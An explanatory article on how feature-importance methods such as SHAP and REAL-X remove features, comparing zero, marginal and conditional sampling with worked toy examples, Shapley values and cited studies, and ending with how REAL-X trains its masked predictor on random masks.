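# Removing Features with REAL-X and Model-X Knockoffs in Feature-Importance Explanations

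## What removing a feature means and why zeros and means mislead

A machine-learning model takes a list of values, its features, and returns a prediction. A hospital model might take a patient's age, blood pressure and forty laboratory results and return the probability that the patient dies within a year. A feature-importance explanation scores each feature, or picks out a small set of them, to show what a prediction depended on. Many methods compute these scores by depriving the model of the information in some features, a step called removal, and recording how its output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 methods that use removal, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used.

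Most models cannot run with a feature missing. A network with 42 inputs needs 42 numbers, so the removed values must be replaced, and the score can depend heavily on the replacements. Obvious choices such as zero or the average can produce an off-distribution input, meaning one that the data would rarely or never contain. REAL-X, a method from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), avoids this problem by training a predictor that answers from whichever features remain visible, so it needs no replacement values. Other methods draw realistic replacements from a learned model of the features. These include model-X knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of features.

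### The three choices behind an explanation

Covert and colleagues describe every removal-based explanation method by three choices. One is how to remove features, which can be done by setting them to zero, averaging the model's output over other values, or training a model that can make predictions without them.

Another choice is which quantity to measure. It may be the predicted probability for one patient, the loss on that patient (a measure of how wrong the prediction is), or the loss over a whole dataset. These can give different results, since a feature can greatly raise the predicted probability while making the prediction less accurate.

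Finally, the results need a summary, because $d$ features give $2^d$ sets that one could leave visible, which is too many to read through. The simplest summary removes one feature at a time and reports the drop. Shapley values, defined below, average over many sets. Some methods, including REAL-X, return a small set of features that is nearly enough for the prediction instead of reporting scores.

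Any option for one of the three choices can be combined with any option for the others. Two explanations of the same prediction may therefore disagree only because they were made with different choices, so anyone judging an explanation should find out which choices produced it before reading the scores.

A feature is removed only if its values have no effect on the result. Some procedures called removal don't meet this requirement. For example, blurring part of a photograph leaves large soft shapes such as mountains visible, so Covert and colleagues do not accept blurring as full removal.

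### The restricted prediction

Write $f$ for the model, $S$ for the set of visible features, $x_S$ for their values in the input under explanation, and $X_{\text{rest}}$ for the removed features, whose values now count as unknown. The restricted prediction is

$$f_S(x_S) = E\left[\, f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid X_S = x_S \,\right].$$

Removing features means keeping the visible values fixed and averaging the model's outputs over the values the removed features could plausibly have had, given the visible ones. If a patient's height and waist measurement stay visible and body weight is removed, the average covers the weights of people with that height and waist measurement, and common weights count more than rare ones.

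Covert and colleagues prove that this is the only way to extend a model to partial inputs that is consistent with both the laws of probability and the real data distribution. Other removal methods are consistent with those laws only under a different distribution, or not at all. Setting removed features to zero, for example, would be correct if every feature were always zero.

### One input, three removals

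Take two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, both standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually move together. The model adds them up and has one odd rule:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2, \text{ plus } 10 \text{ if } |x_1 - x_2| > 1.5.$$

The difference $X_1 - X_2$ has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the odd rule applies to about one data point in 1,250. The input to explain is (2, 2). Its two features are equal, so the rule does not apply and the prediction is 4. We want to know what the prediction becomes without $x_2$.

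*Zero or mean imputation* replaces a removed feature with a fixed value, either zero or the feature's average in the data. Here the average is zero, so both give the model the same input, (2, 0). The features sum to 2 and differ by 2, the rule adds 10, and the output is 12.

*Marginal sampling* replaces removed features with values from other data points, ignoring the visible features. It therefore draws $x_2$ from the standard normal distribution, even though $x_1$ is 2. The sum averages 2 + 0 = 2. The rule applies when the draw is below 0.5 or above 3.5, which has probability 0.6915 + 0.0002, or about 0.69. The average output is 2 + 10 × 0.69 = 8.9.

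*Conditional sampling* replaces removed features with values drawn from their distribution given the visible features. For normal variables with this correlation, $X_2$ given $x_1 = 2$ has mean 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so its standard deviation is 0.44. The sum averages 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. A draw triggers the rule only if it lands about three standard deviations below its mean or nearly four above it. This has probability 0.0015, so the rule adds 0.015 to the average output. The restricted prediction is this average, about 3.8.

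| Removal of $x_2$ | Average sum | From the odd rule | Output | Score of $x_2$ (4 minus output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean imputation | 2 | 10 | 12 | −8 |
| Marginal sampling | 2 | 6.9 | 8.9 | −4.9 |
| Conditional sampling | 3.8 | 0.015 | 3.8 | +0.2 |

Under zero imputation, $x_2$ appears to have lowered the prediction by twice its own size. Under conditional sampling, it raised the prediction slightly. This makes sense because someone who knows that $x_1$ is 2 already expects $x_2$ to be about 1.8, so learning that it is 2 adds 0.2.

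The 12 and most of the 8.9 are artefacts of a rule that has no effect at (2, 2) or at data points near it. In the pair (2, 0), $x_2$ is more than four standard deviations from its expected value given $x_1 = 2$. Nobody writes such a rule into a real network, but a network's outputs in regions without training data are a side effect of how it fit the data elsewhere. As Jethani and colleagues point out, there is no reason to expect anything in particular of those outputs.

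The three numbers also correspond to the steps in Covert and colleagues' derivation of mean imputation, which starts from the restricted prediction. If the features are independent, conditional sampling becomes marginal sampling. If the model is also linear, averaging its outputs is the same as feeding in the average, which is mean imputation. In the example, falsely assuming independence changes the result from 3.8 to 8.9, and falsely assuming linearity changes it from 8.9 to 12.

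Without the odd rule, the three removals give 2, 2 and 3.8, so only part of the gap is an artefact. The rest reflects different answers to whether the information $x_1$ carries about $x_2$ should still count once $x_2$ is removed. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes the trade-off: marginal replacement can create unrealistic combinations, while conditional replacement changes the question. The study uses marginal replacement by default, and there is a serious case for doing so when the explanation should describe the model rather than the data. Conditional sampling also has a drawback that doesn't appear in the example, where the distribution is known exactly. With real data, the distribution has to be estimated, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in the estimate carry over into the explanation.

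### Fixed values on real data

A zero can mislead even without an odd rule, because its meaning is arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, a zero baseline gives a man's gender a score of 0. If men are coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to keep its predictions the same, the same man's gender gets a score of −10.

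Mean imputation solves this problem because the score no longer depends on how the feature is coded. But the mean of a two-valued gender feature falls between male and female, a value that no real record has. In images, a pixel that already equals the baseline cannot be assigned any importance, because replacing it changes nothing. Zero imputation therefore assigns no importance to black pixels, and mean imputation undervalues any region that looks like the average image.

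The choice of baseline also affects the tests that people use to compare explanation methods. A deletion test removes features in the order of their claimed importance and tracks how the output changes, while an insertion test adds them back. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on both tests depends heavily on the baseline.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) presents a correction that takes little compute. It leaves the model frozen and fine-tunes a small linear layer on its outputs to undo the distortion. In the paper's tests on medical images, text and tables, this was competitive with retraining the model or changing its architecture, and sometimes better. But such a correction needs the distortion to have a simple shape in the output, and in the toy example it doesn't. With $x_2$ set to zero, the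 outputs at $x_1$ = −1, 1 and 2 are −1, 1 and 12, while the restricted predictions are −1.9, 1.9 and 3.8. No straight line maps these outputs to the restricted predictions.

### Two routes to the restricted prediction

The conditional distribution is given in the toy example, but not in real data. One could average the model's outputs over rows that match the visible values, but there are often too few matching rows. Chen and colleagues note that if a visible feature is a height of 5.879 feet, the only matching row may belong to the person whose prediction one wants to explain.

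One approach is to fit a conditional sampler, a generative model that draws values for the removed features given the remaining ones. The restricted prediction is then estimated by drawing perhaps a hundred completions of the partial input, running $f$ on each and averaging the outputs. The sampler does not depend on $f$, so one good sampler for a dataset can serve every model that uses the same features. However, each restricted prediction requires many runs of $f$.

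The other route is to train a masked predictor, a model that learns to predict the label, or another model's output, from inputs with randomly hidden features. Once trained, it gives the answer in a single run, without replacement values. In the toy example, the training target would be $f$'s output on real data rows, and training would sometimes hide $x_2$. When $x_2$ is hidden, the predictor must return roughly the same number for all rows where $x_1$ is near 2. The number that minimizes the squared error is the average of $f$ over those rows. Since the rows are real, their $x_2$ values cluster around 1.8, and the average is 3.8.

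Covert and colleagues prove the general version for both squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss in classification. They assume that the hidden features are chosen independently of the row and that the predictor is perfectly trained. A real predictor only comes close to this.

A masked predictor receives a value in place of each hidden feature, often a zero or a special token, so it is easy to confuse with zero imputation. But if that token meant "missing" throughout training and no real feature ever takes its value, the masked input is like the ones the predictor was trained on. Jethani and colleagues therefore define their mask token as a value outside the range of every feature.

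Do the two routes agree? They do when $f$ is the true conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ of the label. Sampling then averages the true probabilities over the plausible completions, and by the ordinary rules of probability

$$\sum_{x_{\text{rest}}} P(y \mid x_S, x_{\text{rest}})\, P(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S) = P(y \mid x_S).$$

The right-hand side is exactly what a masked predictor learns from the labels if its training succeeds. When $f$ is wrong, it matters whether the masked predictor is trained on the labels or on the model's outputs. Suppose a model returns 0.9 for every patient in some group whose true death rate is 0.7, and the visible features identify the group. Sampling and a masked predictor trained on the model's outputs both give 0.9. A masked predictor trained on the labels gives 0.7, which is correct for the patients but describes the model poorly.

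REAL-X uses a masked predictor. Covert and colleagues class it as a surrogate method, their term for one whose masked predictor imitates another model. In their framework, REAL-X measures the loss between the restricted prediction and the full prediction, then selects the set of features that keeps this loss low, with a penalty for each feature in the set. They note that REAL-X can also learn from true labels, so what the explanation describes depends on which version someone used. With true labels, there is no separate model to imitate, and removal amounts to what they call missingness during training.

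### The Shapley value

Removing one feature at a time can hide the importance of features that carry much of the same information. In the toy example with conditional sampling, removing $x_2$ lowers the prediction by only 0.2, and by symmetry so does removing $x_1$, so both features look unimportant. Yet removing both lowers the prediction from 4 to almost 0.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by looking at every set. It is a feature's average effect on the prediction when it is added to every possible subset of the other features, with fixed weights. Chen and colleagues compare it to dividing a company's profit among employees when one knows what the profit would have been for every possible combination of people at work. If $v(S)$ is the watched output with only the features in $S$ visible, and $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, then the Shapley value of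 feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights come from adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each feature's contribution. The values always sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with no features visible. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets, more than a million with twenty features, so most methods estimate the values from a sample of sets.

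With two features both weights are one half. For the input (2, 2) and zero imputation, $x_1$ gets ½(12 − 0) + ½(4 − 12) = 2, and so does $x_2$. Marginal and conditional sampling give 2 and 2 as well. The artefact has vanished, but only because the model and the input treat the two features alike, so that the false +12 and the false −8 fall equally on both. Move to (2, 1.4), a perfectly ordinary data point with a prediction of 3.4, and it returns:

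| Removal | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean imputation | 7.0 | −3.6 |
| Marginal sampling | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Conditional sampling | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Each row adds up to 3.4, apart from rounding. The Shapley value is considered fair because it is the only way to divide the total that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Those conditions apply to $v$, which already includes the removal method, so all three rows satisfy them.

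### How far the scores move on housing data

In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) applied seven removal methods to one model, a random forest that predicts home sale prices in King County, Washington, and summarised each with Shapley values. The explanations emphasised a home's grade under marginal sampling and its square footage under conditional sampling. For one home of 1,360 square feet, size lowered the predicted price by $97,000 under marginal sampling and by $316,000 under conditional sampling.

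These scores have different starting points, so Xu and colleagues also computed a figure that is easier to compare. They took 500 random pairs of homes and divided the difference in the Shapley value of square footage by the difference in square footage. The result is a price per square foot according to each method:

| Removal method | Mean dollars per square foot |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 95 |
| Medians | 149 |
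| TreeSHAP (follows the branches of the trees) | 158 |
| Uniform draws over the feature's range | 170 |
| Marginal sampling, 100 training rows | 172 |
| Conditional sampling, 100 training rows | 234 |
| Marginal sampling, 10 cluster centres | 260 |

The highest figure is almost three times the lowest for the same model, but the definitions of removal don't explain all of that difference. The two marginal rows share a definition and differ only in the background sample, yet they are 88 dollars apart, while marginal and conditional sampling on 100 rows each are 61 apart. The conditional run also used only 100 combinations of features. Rough estimation probably accounts for a good part of the spread, and the individual pairs vary widely, with standard deviations between 214 and 270 dollars. Nobody knows the correct figure for this model, so the comparison cannot show which method came closest.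 Quoting 95 or 260 dollars per square foot as the model's value for size means little without the removal method and the background sample.

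## Deciding whether to explain the model or the data

Marginal and conditional sampling would give a home's square footage different scores even with unlimited data, because they measure different things. Marginal sampling shows which inputs the model's function uses, while conditional sampling shows which inputs carry information about the result, whether or not the function uses them. Anyone who wants to explain a prediction has to decide which of these they want to know before choosing a method.

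Researchers have argued since at least 2019 over whether Shapley values should use the marginal or the conditional version, and they still disagree about which is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software packages use the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

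### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The usual test case is a model that uses only one of its two features. Keep the pair from the earlier example, two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, and the input (2, 2). The model is now simply $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The Shapley value needs the average output for each set of visible features:

| Visible features | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
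|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Only the third row differs. With $x_1$ hidden, its average is 0 under marginal sampling and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under conditional sampling. Both Shapley weights are again one half, so marginal sampling gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 0) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = 0,$$

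and conditional sampling gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 1.8) = 1.1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = 0.9.$$

So $x_2$ gets almost half the credit for a prediction it cannot affect. All of that credit comes from the case where $x_1$ is hidden. Someone who sees only $x_2 = 2$ can guess that the model will return about 1.8, but someone who already knows $x_1$ learns nothing more from $x_2$. A method that removes one feature at a time from the full input gives $x_2$ a score of zero under either kind of sampling. $x_2$ gets credit only in summaries that also use smaller sets of features.

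The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal Shapley values gave BMI no credit. With conditional Shapley values, adding BMI to the list of features to explain gave it some credit and lowered the scores of the others. Conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists, even when the model stays the same.

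### The case for marginal sampling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat feature importance as a causal question about a computer program. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the program. A patient's weight and blood pressure may have common causes, but a technician can type in a different blood pressure without touching the entry for weight. Such a change is an intervention. It breaks the link between the altered input and the rest, so the other inputs should keep their usual joint distribution. This gives

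$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})],$$

where $do$ is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable rather than observing it. The right-hand side is marginal sampling. Observing $x_1 = 2$ would also make a high $x_2$ more likely, and the change in the average output would then mix the effects of both inputs. The argument needs no knowledge of what causes what in the patient's body, only that the inputs determine the output.

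The original SHAP paper defined its scores with conditional sampling and used marginal sampling as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity, and that people who tried to bring it closer to the conditional version made it worse. In their experiments with linear models, marginal scores came closer than conditional ones to the scores they treated as correct, which were each feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. That product is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments show how far apart the two versions can be but not which one is right.

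Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. They rely on a condition they call Dummy, under which a feature that never changes the function's output should get a score of zero. Their linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten features, yet conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven. They warn that a fairness reviewer might see credit for a forbidden feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

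Part of the credit in that experiment came from crude estimation. Sundararajan and Najmi averaged over the data rows that exactly matched the visible values. If no other row shares any of a patient's values, this procedure divides the credit equally among all ten features, regardless of the model. The toy example has no such estimation error, but $x_2$ still gets 0.9.

### The case against it

The causal argument establishes what marginal sampling measures, but it doesn't show that anyone should care how the model behaves on the inputs that marginal sampling creates. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give examples of such inputs in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, including children who are retired and people who finished high school before they were born.

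*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) studies how extrapolation affects permutation importance, a score that shuffles one feature's values across the data rows and records how much worse the model predicts. In a simulation from the 2019 version of the paper, the outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was an irrelevant feature correlated with $x_1$. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, gave $x_2$ too much importance. Splitting the rows by $x_2$ works nearly as well as splitting them by $x_1$ where there are data, so the trees use both. Shuffling then moves the inputs to places where the two kinds of split give different predictions. The predictions of a hundred neural networks trained on the same kind of data varied much more in regions without data, which also raised the apparent importance.

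The forest does split on $x_2$, so the score from marginal sampling is true of the forest. But it may describe behaviour that no user will encounter, and it can lead to bad decisions about the data. When Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high after simple shuffling but low when they shuffled it and then trained a new model. They point out that someone using the first ranking to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

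In outlier detection, replacing feature values can create new outliers. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, generated data with 20 features that normally agree, plus a few outliers in which the first five disagree with the rest. Mixing values from different rows of this dataset also produces an outlier. Their detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation should give the first five features the highest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often.

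Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can also exploit these queries. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can remain biased on real data but get harmless-looking explanations by behaving differently on the artificial inputs that such explainers create. In their tests, racist classifiers appeared innocuous. Accurate conditional sampling prevents this because it evaluates the model only on realistic inputs.

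Sex can vanish from a model's marginal scores while its predictions stay almost the same, even when nobody intends to deceive. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the two networks' conditional scores were nearly the same. The marginal score shows that the new network has stopped relying on the entry for sex, while the conditional scores reflect that it treats people almost exactly as before.

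### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. Marginal sampling is "true to the model" because it gives credit only to features the model uses, while conditional sampling is "true to the data" because it accounts for correlations between features. They support each side with one experiment.

To test the case for marginal Shapley values, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the marginal value is exactly the change in the log odds from setting a feature to its average. A real applicant also can't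 change one entry at a time, since paying off a debt may alter several. The experiment does show why conditional scores are a poor guide to which entries to change, because some of the scores belong to features that have no effect on the decision.

The experiment supporting conditional values used real gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, the sum of 40 of the 1,000 genes plus noise. The researchers fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets most coefficients to zero and tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional sampling gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. This is better evidence than the loan test because the correct answer didn't come from either definition.

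However, changing the model worked about as well. Chen, Janizek and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and explained it with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. The choice between marginal and conditional values therefore depends partly on the choice of model.

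Later work largely accepts that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the marginal version for debugging and the conditional version for predictive importance under the observed data distribution. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) agrees about the conditional version and adds confidence intervals for dataset-wide scores, which existing software for computing those scores doesn't provide. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest a version that draws every removed feature independently, although this creates even less realistic inputs than marginal sampling does.

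### Attempts at a compromise

One proposal is to keep the intervention but discard the unrealistic inputs. ManifoldShap, from Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, draws replacements as marginal sampling does, then averages only over inputs inside a chosen region $Z$ where data occur:

$$v(S) = E[\, f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z \,].$$

In practice, a classifier determines whether an input is inside the region. The method resists manipulation outside the region, and it was less sensitive to correlations than conditional sampling in the paper's tests.

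It does not fully restore the Dummy condition, as the toy example shows. Let $Z$ contain all points where the two features differ by at most 1.5, which covers nearly all the data. With only $x_2 = 2$ visible, the allowed draws of $x_1$ lie between 0.5 and 3.5 and average 1.14. The unused feature then gets ½ × 1.14 = 0.57, between the marginal value of 0 and the conditional value of 0.9. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 1.5, it gets 0.92, so the result depends on the chosen boundary of $Z$.

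*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, so that unrealistic inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that the scores then explain the product rather than the model. They give the example $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$ with two independent standard normal features. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model. The product then depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

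Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest another option, which is to rewrite the model in terms of independent factors and explain those instead. The two kinds of sampling agree when features are independent. In the toy example, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ are independent, and the model is half the sum plus half the difference. At (2, 2), the sum gets a score of 2 and the difference gets 0 with either kind of sampling. However, these scores don't measure how much $x_1$ mattered on its own, and with real data, independent factors may be hard to find or name.

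Borgonovo and colleagues' 2026 proposal still takes the conditional approach but simplifies the sampling. They convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the results back. The new points follow the data distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the conversion. One advantage they note of simple shuffling is that, with squared error and a perfect predictor, a feature's score is zero only if the model doesn't depend on it.

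Causal versions of the Shapley value use a graph of which features cause which. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) finds that the causal values equal the conditional values for some simple graphs. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues prefer the marginal and conditional versions because the causal graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

### The label or the model's output

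Calling conditional sampling "true to the data" is misleading, because the method still averages the model's outputs, including its errors. Whether to explain the observed label or the model's output is a separate choice from how to sample the removed features.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, a paper mainly about explanations that hide information in their choice of features, give this choice a precise form. An explanation method needs a joint distribution of inputs and labels. To explain the data, one uses the distribution the data came from. To explain a model, one keeps the distribution of the inputs, $F(x)$, and replaces the recorded labels with labels drawn from the model:

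$$q(x, y) = F(x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's predicted probability of label $y$. If a hospital model gives a patient a 90% risk of death, the patient's new label is "died" with probability 0.9, whether or not the patient died. The rest of the method stays the same. Puli and colleagues note that the literature often doesn't clearly distinguish explaining the model from explaining the data, and cite the REAL-X paper as an example.

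Their model explanation differs from what Janzing and colleagues mean by explaining the model, because the inputs still come from $F(x)$ and the explanation can therefore give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. To compare the two choices, suppose the model is still $f = x_1$ but the true outcome equals $x_2$ on average. The model uses the wrong feature but still predicts fairly well because the two are correlated. With the label as the target, the expected outcome at (2, 2) is 0 with no features visible, 1.8 with only $x_1$ visible, and 2 with $x_2$ or both visible. This gives $x_1$ a Shapley value of 0.9 and $x_2$ a value of 1.1.

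| Target | Sampling | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Marginal | 2 | 0 |
| Model output | Conditional | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Label | Conditional | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The table omits marginal sampling with the label as target because marginal sampling can create patients who don't exist. The model can make predictions for these patients, but they have no observed outcomes. Learning how an outcome responds when one feature changes requires an experiment or causal assumptions. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant if setting it to different values changes the distribution of the outcome, and distinguishes this from statistical association and usefulness for prediction.

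Explaining the model and explaining the data give the same conditional scores when the model is perfect, so the two are easy to confuse. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten other yes-or-no features, mostly about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values closely matched the conditional values of the original forest. The agreement is reassuring for a good model, but people often want an explanation because they suspect that the model is bad.

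### Choosing by purpose

An audit of a model should explain the model's output. Marginal sampling is the natural way to find which input features the model's function uses, for instance when debugging it or checking that it ignores a forbidden field. The auditor also needs conditional scores if the features are strongly correlated or if the model's builder has a reason to mislead the auditor. A sensitive feature with a low marginal score and a high conditional score is worth investigating, although ordinary correlation can also produce this pattern.

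Detecting bias that enters through a proxy feature calls for conditional sampling, again with the model's output as the target. For example, a lender may have removed ethnicity from the inputs while the model still uses postcodes that largely reveal it. The auditor can include ethnicity as an extra feature in the explanation, as in the BMI example, and see whether it gets credit. If it does, ethnicity carries information about the model's predictions. This doesn't identify the proxy, so the auditor then looks for inputs that have high marginal scores and are correlated with ethnicity.

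In scientific discovery, researchers should usually explain the label and use conditional sampling. REAL-X can do this when its masked predictor learns from true labels. A gene with a high score is a candidate for further tests, but its score may come entirely from its correlation with another gene that causes the outcome. Researchers who want causes need an experiment or a defensible causal graph, which methods such as *cc-Shapley* (2026) build into the importance score.

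## Training REAL-X and what its tests showed

REAL-X trains two networks to choose the small set of features that makes up its explanation. The selector takes an input and outputs, for each feature, the probability that it belongs in the explanation. The masked predictor then predicts the label from the selected features alone. If it succeeds, the selection ought to contain the features that mattered. A trained selector explains a new input in one run, whereas LIME and the usual SHAP software can need thousands of runs of the model. Two earlier methods, L2X and INVASE, also pair a selector with a predictor. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X after finding that both can make accurate predictions from meaningless selections.

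### How a selection can give away the answer

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X to find the $k$ features that have the highest mutual information with a model's output, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about it. Measuring mutual information requires the probability of each output given only the selected features. This probability is unknown for most models, so L2X trains a predictor to approximate it, replacing the other features with zeros. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022), which criticises replacing features with a constant in this way, shows that L2X in effect maximises a lower bound on a likelihood.

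Keeping or dropping a feature is an all-or-nothing choice, which gradient descent cannot adjust in small steps. During training, L2X therefore multiplies the features by numbers between 0 and 1, most of them close to 0 or 1, so that it can train the selector and the predictor together. The user sets $k$ in advance, and it is the same for every input.

Yoon, Jordon and Schaar proposed INVASE a little later. It lets the number of selected features vary from one input to the next and penalizes each feature selected. It trains its selector with actor-critic learning, a reinforcement learning technique, and adds a third "baseline" network to help with training.

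In both methods, the predictor trains on the features the selector picks, so its input contains both their values and information about which features were picked. *Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, a plain-language account of REAL-X, gives the example of a classifier for pictures of dogs and cats. The selector picks a pixel on the left for every dog and one on the right for every cat. The predictor then learns to identify the animal from the pixel's position, whatever its colour. This is an example of encoding, in which the choice of features carries information about the label beyond the features' values.

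Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 1 states that a single selected feature can encode the class if there are at least as many features as classes. The proof assigns a different feature to each class. The selector works out the class from the full input and selects the assigned feature. A penalty on the number of features makes the problem worse, because this code is penalized less than any genuine explanation that needs two or more features. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image and ten classes, or about 78 pixels per class, so the choice of pixel can also encode a degree of confidence. In Jethani and colleagues' experiment, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST from a single selected pixel, while a model that received the whole image reached 97.8%.

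The fault in Lemma 2 is harder to notice than a one-pixel explanation of a digit, because the selected features do matter. It involves control-flow features, which determine which other features matter for the label. For example, suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the label is $a$ if $c = 0$ and $b$ if $c = 1$. When $a$ and $b$ differ, $c$ is needed to know the label. But a jointly trained selector can pick only $a$ when $c = 0$ and only $b$ when $c = 1$. The predictor then repeats the value it receives and is always right. The explanation omits $c$, even though $c$ determines which flip sets the label.

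According to Lemma 2, the best jointly trained solution leaves out the control-flow features when the label follows a decision tree whose branches end in separate sets of other features. The choice of set already reveals the branch, so also selecting the control-flow features would only add to the penalty. In a hospital, a control-flow feature might be the ward or the type of admission, which determines which laboratory results are relevant. An explanation that listed the right laboratory results but omitted the ward would look reasonable to a doctor.

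### Training the masked predictor on random masks

REAL-X prevents its predictor from learning the selector's code by never training it on the selector's choices. For each training row, it hides every feature independently with probability 0.5, puts a mask token in its place and trains the predictor to give the observed label a high probability. If $r$ is the random mask, with $r_i = 1$ for a visible feature, and $m(x, r)$ is the masked input, the objective is

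$$\max_\theta \; E_{x,y}\, E_{r_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)} \bigl[\log q_\theta(y \mid m(x, r))\bigr].$$

No step draws a replacement value, so there is no model of the features that could be wrong. What the predictor learns for each set of visible features follows from a short calculation. Fix the mask and the visible values $x_r$. Over all rows that share them, the average of the objective is

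$$\sum_y P(y \mid x_r) \log q_\theta(y \mid m(x, r)) = -H\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x_r)\bigr) - \text{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x_r)\,\|\,q_\theta\bigr).$$

The first term, the entropy of the true distribution, doesn't depend on the predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so the best possible predictor returns $P(y \mid x_r)$. Each subset of the $d$ features is visible with probability $2^{-d}$, so this holds for every subset.

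The calculation works only because the mask is independent of the row, so knowing which features are hidden provides no information about the label. In L2X and INVASE, the mask comes from a network that has received the full input, so their best predictor returns $P(y \mid x_s, s)$, the probability given both the selected values and the selection $s$. In the coin example, if only $a = 1$ is visible, a predictor trained on random masks must allow for both values of $c$. It gives label 1 a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, while the jointly trained predictor gives it a probability of 1. Covert and colleagues likewise note that L2X's interpretation in terms of mutual information holds only if the predictor's output equals the true probability given the visible features.

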